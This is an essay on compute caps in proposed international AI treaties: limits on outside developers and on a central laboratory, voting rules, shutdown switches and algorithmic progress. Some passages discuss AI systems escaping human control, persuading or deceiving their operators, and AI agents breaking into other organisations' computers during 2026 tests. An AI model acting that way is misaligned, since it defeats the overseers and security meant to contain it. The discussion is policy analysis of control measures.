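Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would ban developing, possessing or using AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, with no exception for systems trained before the treaty. GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, was already on sale when they published the draft in 2023. Read literally, the treaty would require governments to shut down the leading chatbots and make everyone who had downloaded Llama 3 or DeepSeek-R1 delete it. A government could shut down a company's service, but it couldn't find every copy of a model on private computers.

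Scher and colleagues let people keep using older models and restrict only further training. This is much easier to enforce, but it favours established developers. A company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty could go on selling it, while a newcomer could use only a hundredth of that compute to train a competing model.

Developers who expected a treaty would also try to finish their largest training runs before it took effect, because those models would stay legal. The more capable those models were, the less a low cap on new training would achieve. Negotiators could avoid this by setting an earlier cut-off date, such as the day talks began, and applying the limits to any model trained after it. They would then have to decide what to do with models trained between that date and the treaty taking effect. The same problem affects Forethought's test of good standing, which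 has no starting date. A country where a company had passed 10^27 FLOP before the treaty existed might fail the test from the outset.

### MIRI's argument for a low cap

MIRI says that it isn't committed to its specific numbers and wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. Its case for a ban at 10^24 FLOP starts from the claim that nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system would need. Scaling laws don't answer this, because they forecast how well a model will predict the next word in a text, which is hard to translate into an ability such as designing a weapon or automating research. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are improving quickly. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP would be too little to create superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement.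 Setting the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP is a further gamble that secret research after the agreement wouldn't reduce the compute needed to that level.

The claim is correct, but it supports caution in general rather than the specific limit of 10^24. MIRI said in 2025 that the frontier models of the time, trained with far more compute, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. On that evidence, a cap at the 2025 frontier would also have been safe at first. This is harder to say of a cap at the 2026 frontier, after several companies' systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

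MIRI's next premise is that setting the cap too high may be a permanent mistake. The parties can raise a cap that is too low, but if it is too high, someone may build a system that nobody can contain. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. This is the strongest part of the argument, because even someone who thinks the danger unlikely should want some margin against an error that can't be corrected.

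The premise doesn't establish how large the margin should be, though, since taken alone it would justify a cap of 10^20 as easily as one of 10^24. The harm from a low cap can also be permanent. Raising the limit later doesn't help a patient who has already died for lack of a drug that a larger model would have helped to find. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would forgo a huge amount of value. Scher and colleagues add that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information. They consider this worthwhile because they regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as intolerable. A government that put the chance at one in ten thousand would weigh these drawbacks differently and might refuse to sign, and a strict treaty protects nobody if the main powers reject it.

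MIRI also argues that algorithms will improve before the treaty takes effect, which it imagines happening one to two years after the draft's publication. At the threefold yearly rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a 2025 run of between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the training runs of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. On that trend, a developer in late 2026 could build a model about as capable as these without exceeding the cap. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster.

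This reduces what people would appear to lose under the cap, because both of those models were close to the frontier in 2025. People would keep AI of about that quality and any more capable models trained before the treaty. But this is an extrapolation, not a test result. Developers seldom publish their training totals, so nobody can reliably match the test scores of 2026 models to this amount of compute.

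Better algorithms also explain only part of MIRI's margin. If algorithms improve threefold a year, two years of progress would justify setting the cap at one-ninth of the level considered safe, but training runs on clusters of 100,000 H100s use 100 to 1,000 times the proposed cap. Most of the gap between the cap and the frontier is therefore precaution based on MIRI's view of how dangerous AI is, and a reader who doesn't share that view has little reason to accept that precaution.

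Some arms control treaties have set limits below what states already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The treaty shows that states will sometimes accept a reduction, but the navies could count the ships they were giving up, whereas a cap on training would require governments to forgo systems whose value nobody yet knows.

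### The case for a cap near or above the frontier

A higher cap would be easier to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. Each would take about a month, but 1,000 chips fit in an ordinary commercial building. MIRI chose to give this little weight. It also admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably detect clusters of 16 H100s, the size above which its treaty would require monitoring. A group with 16 hidden chips would need years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so enforcing the ban depends less on finding such small clusters than enforcing the approval level does.

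A higher cap would also affect fewer people. At 10^27 FLOP, almost every university, hospital and company could carry on as before, and governments would have less reason to fear that inspections would expose trade secrets. Forethought mainly wants to give one international project at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down at critical moments without a rival overtaking it. A limit near the frontier fits that aim because the project only has to stop others from catching up. Such a limit wouldn't suit MIRI, which wants nobody to approach superintelligence.

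Algorithmic progress is the main difficulty with a cap on computing power. If the cap is set at the amount used to train today's best models, any gain in efficiency would let developers surpass those models without exceeding the cap. Forethought would let the central body change the cap, while MIRI would restrict research that makes training more efficient. *A Narrow Path* aims for a solution that lasts at least 20 years, but no fixed cap would work for that long if algorithms kept improving.

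A high cap therefore needs either frequent cuts or limits on research. A low cap can still work after a delay, but it requires inspectors to find much smaller sites. For a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, a ban at 10^24 is easier to defend than one at 10^27, but only if it takes effect soon, before models already trained at the frontier become dangerous.

### Binding companies instead of training runs

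Some critics would drop limits on training runs and instead regulate the organisations that carry them out. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for doing this through United States domestic law in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their sample clause would cover any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

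Part of their argument is that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's capabilities. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month, OpenAI released a first version of its reasoning model o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

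Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a compute rule would have to settle. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, do the repeated operations count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, should the rules cover a small model built with it? They think legislators could answer these questions, but expect that the answers would soon be out of date and that companies would design their models to stay just below the threshold.

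The other main argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large one. American law already regulates banks partly as whole firms, because their products change quickly and their safety depends on how the whole firm behaves. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because medicines change slowly.

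A spending limit would leave serious gaps in a treaty. A company could pay for hundreds of training runs at 10^24 FLOP, at about $1 million each, without reaching $1 billion. The clause could apply to state laboratories, but governments can hide military budgets far more easily than data centres, and a dollar buys different amounts of research in different countries. Heim and Koessler list as an advantage of training compute that outsiders can verify it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want rules for a different purpose, to help governments learn about the risks, and their sample clause prohibits nothing.

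The idea is more useful as an addition to a cap, a combination that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as a possibility. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty already does this to some extent, since its audits cover the developer's security and risk management as well as the model. A treaty could go further and require any organisation above a certain level of spending to admit auditors, even if each of its training runs stayed within the cap. The auditors could look for practices that a limit on single runs misses, such as distilling a larger model, retraining one repeatedly in small steps, or relying on very heavy inference.

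## What limit, if any, binds the central body

A treaty that caps everyone else's compute must also specify what its central body may do. Some drafters would let that body train the world's largest models and others would restrict it to inspection, but almost none set a compute limit for it.

Treaties bind the states that join them, and an international organisation is a legal person separate from those states. If a clause obliges only "each State Party" to prohibit large training runs, it applies to the organisation's laboratory only through the country that hosts it. Drafters who want to limit or exempt the central body need to say so in the treaty.

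### Sole developers

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure facility, MAGIC, that would be "the only organization authorized to train advanced AI models" above a compute threshold. They suggest capping everyone else at 10^24 FLOP but give no figure for a higher cap on MAGIC itself.

The proposal limits MAGIC through a procedure. MAGIC would begin by experimenting on the largest existing models (in 2023, systems like GPT-4) and looking for designs whose workings people can understand. Its first goal would be a model no more capable than existing ones but "provably safe". If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models, and if it failed, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Early work would deal with narrow scientific problems, and general-purpose systems would come later.

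This procedure depends on what counts as proof, and nobody knows how to prove a large neural network safe. A strict reading of the condition would hold MAGIC at the level of GPT-4 indefinitely, while a loose one would accept any evidence that MAGIC's own managers found convincing. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Miotti and Wasil, adds that innovation would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial. This would involve outsiders, but the paper doesn't specify which leaders and experts would decide, or how.

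*A Narrow Path* follows much the same principle, pairing an international laboratory called GUARD with a ban on competitors.

TAISC is the only one of these plans that sets a numerical compute limit for the central laboratory. Its Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models using up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans training unconditionally. Scholefield and colleagues say the laboratory would also research the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue its developers' intended goals). Its limit is 250 times the limit for everyone else, but modest by later standards, since training Llama 3, which the public can download, took more compute.

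*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Duncan Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) also restricts its proposed joint laboratory, but by risk instead of compute. Nobody, including the laboratory, could develop AI of "unacceptable" risk until adequate means of controlling it existed. A limit on risk addresses what people fear more directly than a limit on FLOP does. But somebody would have to estimate a model's risk before the laboratory trained it, and nobody can yet do that well.

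### A project that outspends its rivals

Forethought calls its project "Intelsat for AGI" and expects it to build superintelligence eventually. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The extra compute is meant to give the project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

Neither multiple works as a limit. Both illustrate an ambition, and both are relative to the size of the runs that companies would have carried out without the treaty. Once members stopped those runs, nobody could observe how large they would have been.

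Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. At roughly $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, that would buy 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times the level at which outsiders need permission. Forethought doubts that politicians would readily invest that much in one project, so a lack of funding might limit the central body before any rule did.

The nearest thing to a rule is a "responsible scaling policy", which members would have to approve by a two-thirds vote. AI companies use this name for documents that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Members could include a compute limit in theirs, but the treaty text does not require one. The preamble defines safe models as ones that developers have tested extensively to "minimise" the risk of losing control, but it sets no level of risk at which training must stop.

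### Agencies that research or inspect

Miotti and Wasil leave any limit on the central body to later negotiations. Under Article VI of their draft, the agency that enforces the treaty would also be responsible for "researching highly powerful artificial intelligence systems". It could lift the ban on large systems if it obtained "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

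Article VI is hard to reconcile with Article II, which bans the systems the agency is supposed to study and has no exemption for the agency. If the agency set up its laboratory in Geneva, for example, Switzerland would have a duty to prohibit those systems. The agency could restrict itself to theory and small models, but that work seems unlikely to produce compelling evidence about superintelligence.

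Article VI also gives the agency no power to lift the draft's separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence. But lifting the compute threshold would free every company and army from it, as well as the agency. The agency would also judge the evidence of its own competence, and its powers would increase greatly if it judged favourably. A better clause would let the agency apply for permission and have someone else decide.

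The technical body proposed by Scher and colleagues has no research programme of this kind. Article III of the related draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website gives the equivalent agency a conference of all parties to set policy and the budget, an elected executive council and a technical secretariat. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, which does not make such weapons itself, has the same three organs.

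The exceptions in Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* let others train above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, but the agency gets no general right to do so itself. MIRI summarises Article I of its agreement as forbidding parties from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. A laboratory run by the agency would be in some party's jurisdiction, so that party would have to stop it from pursuing superintelligence.

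| Central body | May it exceed the limit on outsiders? | Compute limit of its own | Other restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Yes | None | Proof of safety before it expands |
| TAISC laboratory | Yes | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Unconditional ban above that figure |
| Joint laboratory (*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*) | Yes | None in FLOP | Ban on "unacceptable" risk |
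| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Yes | None | Scaling policy, votes and shutdown switches |
| Research agency (Miotti and Wasil) | Unclear | None | "Compelling evidence" before it lifts the ban |
| Technical body (Scher and colleagues) | No general right | None separate from the parties' | Bans in the host country |

The literature on enforcement has the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the thresholds in treaty proposals but has no separate entry for a central body, so it does not help determine how much the body's limit should differ from everyone else's.

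### Rules that a treaty could choose

A treaty could exempt the central body from any cap, as the MAGIC proposal does. The clause would be short, but how much computing power the body used would then depend entirely on its own judgement. Its governing board would have to be able to refuse its own scientists, and its security would have to withstand the best-funded intelligence services. Inspectors could check whether the body had followed its procedures, but they would have no numerical limit to hold it to.

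If the central body had a higher fixed cap, as in TAISC, inspectors could count its operations the same way they would count anyone else's. The cap is hard to choose because it has to be high enough for useful research and low enough to be safe. MIRI admits that even 10^24 is a gamble, and the uncertainty is greater at 250 times any given limit.

The body could also work under the same cap as everyone else. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* comes close to this if read literally. It calls for thresholds on the compute used to train "any given AI model" and for a "CERN for AI Safety", named after the European particle physics laboratory. The letter does not exempt the proposed body from the thresholds, though it describes the body as a platform for developing safe AI.

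If a treaty lets people keep older models, a laboratory under the common cap could still study ones trained with far more compute than the cap allows, look for ways they fail and develop methods of reading their internal workings. Nobody would have to trust it with anything denied to others. But a method that works on existing models may fail on more capable ones, and the laboratory would be unable to test whether it does. For this reason, some critics of MIRI's agreement say it has no exit plan. Its defenders answer that the governing body can relax the rules once researchers produce credible safety cases.

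A treaty could use safety cases to raise the central body's computing limit in steps. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already have to write them. The central body would train a model up to its current limit, test it, and submit a safety case for the next level. An independent panel would accept or reject the case, and a rejection would leave the current limit in force.

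The size of each step matters because the panel has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Going from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP would take five rounds of approval in threefold steps but only two in tenfold steps. With smaller steps, the panel has less to predict each time, but the whole process takes longer and costs more. MAGIC's procedure is similar but has no maximum step, standard of proof or outside judge.

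If a treaty includes a laboratory at all, the most defensible rule is to raise its computing limit in steps, because the limit stays in place if no one acts. The increases may be very slow, since today's evaluations can't certify a system as safe and an honest panel might reject the first few applications. That seems to be how the rule should work, given the reason for having a cap, though people who want superintelligence soon would consider it a defect.

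### The objection to any exemption

Some supporters of a compute cap think that exempting an international laboratory would defeat its purpose. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments need a cap because nobody knows how to build AI safely beyond some level of capability.
2. The main danger is that the system escapes human control, and this danger doesn't depend on who built it.
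3. An international body would have no special knowledge of how to control such a system.
4. The body therefore couldn't build one safely either.

They also argue against exempting the international body from the cap. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is harmless, every government will want to exceed it for important projects of its own. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be fatal, the international body shouldn't exceed it either. People may also accept a rule with no exceptions, even for curing cancer, more readily than a rule that lets one privileged group build what everyone else is forbidden to build.

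The premise about ignorance is true of superintelligence but not of every training run above 10^24 FLOP, since companies have trained many models above that level without catastrophe. The low caps include a large margin for error, and a careful laboratory might do useful work within it.

This also weakens the dilemma, because the total risk depends on how many people use up the margin. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each run above the cap carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. One laboratory that carried out a single run would add a risk of 0.1 per cent. If a hundred laboratories did the same, the chance of at least one disaster would be

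1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5 per cent

So there can be a reason to let only one body exceed the cap, even if it is no more skilled than the others. The calculation doesn't support leaving a laboratory uncapped, though, since the risk of a run presumably rises with the capability of the model. The objection seems right when a body is allowed to build superintelligence on its own judgement, unless someone can show that the body would know more than today's developers do.

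Supporters of MAGIC try to show this by pointing out that it would have no competitors. *Taking control* argues that a global cap would let MAGIC study how to control powerful systems without racing to build them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that some designs are safer but less capable for the same compute, so no company facing competitors would choose them. They call this loss of capability a "safety tax" and concede that there is little evidence yet for such designs. Having time and no competitors would help researchers look for a way to control powerful systems, but it wouldn't guarantee that one exists.

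The most convincing reply is that the central body would develop AI more slowly, provided that it really would. MAGIC would stop if it couldn't prove its models safe. Forethought concedes that larger training runs would speed up AI development, but would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for the power to pause and restart work. It thinks that pausing for even a few months at the right moment could be hugely valuable. That may be true, but the project would reach the dangerous period sooner, with less safety research done, and would then depend on its managers to recognise the right moment and stop.

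Better security is only a partial answer. Hausenloy and colleagues would isolate MAGIC from the internet, divide its researchers into separate groups, monitor their private lives and imprison those who leaked secrets. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and kept its nature secret from 1942 to 1946. The example is weak because the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union during those years. Such security makes theft harder but does less to stop a system from persuading or deceiving the people allowed to use it.

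The break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026 suggest that money and expertise are not enough to prevent such incidents. The developers were among the best funded in the world, with large security budgets and strong commercial reasons to avoid embarrassment. There is little reason to expect better results from an international body that worked in the same way.

But the incidents don't test MAGIC's design, because the laboratories were competing with one another and their test environments evidently had some route to the outside world. A facility with no internet connection would have closed that route, though not the route through its own staff. The incidents are more relevant to Forethought, which names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies whose systems were involved, as possible contractors. Forethought would need to explain what the project would make these companies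 do differently.

A central laboratory could also undermine the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that MAGIC might find a method for getting the same capability from smaller models. If the method leaked, others could apply it to larger models, or build a dangerous system without exceeding their limit. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before it is shared, even with scientists from member states. An inspectorate with no laboratory produces fewer methods that could leak.

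### Votes in Forethought's project

Forethought worries more about one country taking over an international project than about the project escaping all control. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting power would depend on ownership shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

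Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, and they include the choice of contractor, the values built into the AI, deployment, the release of model weights and changes to the treaty. The list doesn't include permission for outside training runs or the size of the project's own runs. Unless the scaling policy limited the project's runs, the United States could set the scale of the largest AI project in the world by itself, and the other founders would have a say only when it wanted to deploy the result.

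The two-thirds rule is also less secure than it appears. Companies may buy equity but get no votes, and the draft doesn't specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity or of the equity that carries votes. If only voting equity counts and companies own N per cent of the total, the American share of the votes is

52 / (100 − N)

This reaches two-thirds when N is 22, so the United States could make major decisions alone if companies bought 22 of the 23 per cent on offer. If all equity counts, it would need another 14.7 percentage points, almost everything the other eight founders own together. The treaty is missing the one word that would settle whether all equity counts.

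Forethought's summary includes a second safeguard, which requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to reach the required six. The treaty text in the appendix omits this condition. Restoring it would restrain the United States more than any adjustment of the shares, because the outcome would depend on how many countries agree rather than on money alone.

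### Switches, sites and divided weights

The project's physical checks are meant to stop a member that ignores the votes. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut them down. If the American government tried to seize the project after it had built AGI, the other founders could turn the data centres off.

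This intentionally gives New Zealand as much power to stop the project as the United States has. It also lets each founder blackmail the others, and gives an attacker nine governments to hack or bribe. A switch might fail in the case it was designed for, because a government that controls the building can probably disconnect it. The other founders would still have their half of the data centres, but the United States would have the other half, which might be enough to run a finished model.

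Model weights need separate protection because anyone who has a copy can run the model elsewhere. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if this is technically feasible, and distributing parts to the founders so that unlocking the model would take at least two-thirds of them. Cryptographers have a standard way to do something similar with a file's encryption key. To require six of nine founders, a computer hides the key as one value on a random degree-five polynomial curve and gives each founder a different point from elsewhere on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to reconstruct the curve and recover the key, but five learn nothing about it because their points are consistent with every possible key.

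The mathematics is sound, but it protects only stored copies. The weights must be in usable form to train or run a model, and a training run can keep a working copy on machines in some country's territory for months. Specialised hardware can keep data encrypted until it enters the chip, but the founders would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which would usually be American.

These checks are also weaker in the treaty text than in the summary. The text omits the switches and the divided weights. It places half the compute in the United States and half in "a Founding Member country or countries". Since the United States is a founding member, all of it could legally be there. These errors are easy to fix, but they matter because the physical checks are the only ones that would still work if a government decided to break the treaty.

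### Concentration of power

A body with the sole right to build the most capable AI could dominate everyone else, even if its technology is safe. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of an international project compared with regulated private companies. It defends the international project by arguing that the realistic alternative may be an American government project with no foreign partners, and that even a weak foreign veto would be an improvement on that.

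It also argues that a coalition of democracies is unlikely to turn authoritarian, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on safeguards. It adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want this than one leader chosen at random. The argument about the median leader works when countries have equal votes. If votes are weighted and the United States holds 52 per cent, the median vote on every ordinary decision is American, so the other leaders' intentions don't affect the result.

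The other founders would have some leverage outside the voting rules. The Netherlands could refuse to supply the machines that make advanced chips, and several founders could close their markets to American AI. Forethought expects threats like these to help bring the United States into the project. The threats would be much less useful once AGI existed, when the United States might no longer need new chips urgently. The draft is only an interim arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The smaller founders could end up negotiating those terms when their position was weakest, so they would do better to settle them at the start.

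Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single laboratory, and suggest a coordinated network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. Each would have its own scientific direction, but more sites would be harder to secure.

### China and poorer states

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes that the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder. It leaves Taiwan out too, partly to make it easier for China to join later. But if China bought the whole 23 per cent on offer and won over every country that held part of the 10 per cent reserve, together they would have 33 per cent of the votes, still too few to block a major decision, which takes just over a third. The United States and the other founders, voting together, would have 67 per cent and could always outvote everyone else.

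China has little apparent reason to give up its own frontier training for that. Forethought admits that its plan is less likely to include China than a UN-led project, and that this could lead to a race or a conflict. It prefers the smaller coalition because it thinks a UN project would be less feasible, more likely to stall in the Security Council and more generous to authoritarian governments. But if China stays out, Forethought's project loses the monopoly that was supposed to let it slow down.

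MAGIC's designers want the United States and China to champion the project together, and suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would give the two countries equal vetoes over training. A body that only inspects is easier for rivals to agree on, since neither has to worry about who will own the superintelligence.

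Poorer states would have little influence over Forethought's project, which its author calls "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but perhaps the only feasible form of international control. The project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people would receive about 0.08 per cent of the equity. India would receive about 0.9 per cent, just short of the 1 per cent of investment required for a seat on the board.

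The draft also promises these countries a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" but doesn't define the phrase. A two-thirds vote could take away their good standing. For a government with no prospect of building advanced AI, the offer may still be better than receiving nothing from an American monopoly.

Hausenloy and colleagues promise more. Under their proposal, every country could join MAGIC, and members would share its discoveries and any profits equitably. Many countries would observe the moratorium, but only a small, vetted group of scientists would do the most sensitive research. MAGIC might also give safety researchers elsewhere remote access to its computing power. A medical discovery is easy to share, so the promise is credible for early scientific results. It is less credible for a general-purpose system that could replace much of a country's workforce, because the members that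 housed and guarded the system would have the most to gain from keeping it to themselves.

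## How the limits would change over time

Any compute cap, whether for outsiders or for a central body, loosens as algorithms improve, even if nobody changes the number. Researchers describe this in terms of *effective compute*, meaning training FLOP adjusted for better algorithms so that runs from different years are comparable. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP allows

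effective compute = C × g^t

To hold effective compute at its original level, the parties would have to lower the cap to

C / g^t

Suppose g is 3. After five years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, about six times the compute used for Llama 3. To keep capabilities level, the cap would have to fall to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which four H100 chips could perform in a month.

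Cheaper hardware adds to the problem by letting more people afford the same number of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 each year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this makes a given capability 3.9 times cheaper every year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $1,100 in five years.

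### When outsiders catch up with the central body

Suppose that a central body may use R times as much compute as anyone else. Outsiders reach the level at which it started when C × g^t equals R × C, which takes

t = ln R / ln g years

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Central body's cap as a multiple of the external cap (R) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
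| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 250 (as in TAISC) | 5.0 years | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 adds only about two years at g = 3 and ten months at g = 16.

The central body could use the better algorithms too, so it would stay R times ahead if it kept training at its own cap. But by then any company could build the kind of AI that the treaty had once allowed only in a guarded laboratory.

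The formula assumes that both caps stay fixed, that outsiders get the better algorithms, and that g is constant and the same for large and small runs. If the central body kept its discoveries secret, outsiders would depend on their own research and catch up more slowly, although a leak could close much of the gap at once.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's prediction error, L, to its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D:

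L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, as if later developers had larger models and more data than they did. They got the threefold figure by fitting this formula to models from 2012 to 2023. Their data cover only initial training and end before developers began to train models to reason at length.

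Several other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and other researchers' estimate of about threefold, based on falling prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

Two studies from December 2025 point to faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. The team, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, then modelled the score as

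score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models of one generation share the same algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, then

g = e^(Δb / k)

Their values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k make g about 6, but the result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed only the models with the best algorithms at each date, their central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

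MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a slightly different quantity, the rate at which later developers can match an existing level of capability with less compute. For each test score, the author calculated a yearly rate by fitting a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16× per year, while an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60×, which would halve the necessary compute every two months. Taking earlier research into account, the author expected a g of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would fall between 2 and 200.

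Commenters on the full post thought this figure was too high. They pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, that test questions leak into training data, and that newer models may score better because they reason for longer, not because their training was more efficient. The high figure is still relevant because outsiders in the two-cap calculation are catching up. But outsiders probably catch up partly by learning from larger models' answers, which they couldn't do if the central body kept its models to itself.

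All of these rates may also depend on the size of the runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, partly by extrapolation, that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from switching from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, and from balancing model size and data better. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. Since developers were also increasing their compute about fourfold a year, some of the progress that seemed to come from steady discoveries may have come from larger runs. If so, a cap that stopped runs from growing would also reduce g.

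Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, so negotiators can't base a treaty on one value of g. A g of 3 is a sensible minimum for planning, because if the parties assume slow progress and are wrong, their cap will be too loose. Their procedure for changing the cap should also be able to handle a g of 16.

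### Procedures for changing the numbers

Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, the parties would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the thresholds. They expected the thresholds to fall, but they included no voting rule and didn't specify whether a decision would bind a state that opposed it. One government might therefore be able to block every cut until the parties had created the agency that is supposed to take over the reviews. If algorithms were improving during a deadlock, the effect would be the same as relaxing the cap.

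Annual meetings may also be too infrequent. To keep effective compute from more than doubling between cuts, the parties would have to lower the limits about every seven and a half months at g = 3 and every three months at g = 16.

Every cut to the threshold would also conflict with the draft's ban on possessing large models. If a company legally trained a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and the conference lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^23 a year later, the company would be breaking the law by keeping the model. A better rule would apply the threshold in force when training began. The MIRI draft avoids the problem because its limits apply to training runs, not to finished models.

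Normally the technical body proposes a new threshold, and the United States or China can veto it. Scher and colleagues also provide a faster procedure for when waiting would pose a security risk. The director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that requires monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and each council member has a veto. The technical body would get some warning of better training methods by testing models from declared runs. If models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP scored much higher than those trained with the same compute a year earlier, somebody would probably have found such methods.

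The drafters argue that requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them, but the requirement makes the limits just as hard to tighten. China could block a cut that the United States considered urgent. The text is unclear on whether the director-general could declare the same emergency again on day 31. The emergency power also allows increases. A thousand H100s take about a month to perform 10^24 operations, so a temporary increase might last long enough for someone to train a model that would still exist after the old limit returned. Emergency changes should only be allowed to lower the limits.

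Countries outside the executive council would have little influence. Amendments to the treaty would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them, while other parties could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. A government that objected could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender its larger chip clusters or permanently disable them.

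Another approach is to announce future limits in advance. The thresholds for monitoring and for the ban would both rise slightly every day, and a neutral board of experts could vote to lower them quickly if someone discovered a more efficient method. The gradual rise would avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. Developers could plan around such a schedule, but the rising limits would add to algorithmic progress instead of offsetting it. If the limits doubled each year while algorithms improved threefold, the effective compute allowed would grow sixfold a year. This approach also relies on safety research keeping pace with the rising limits.

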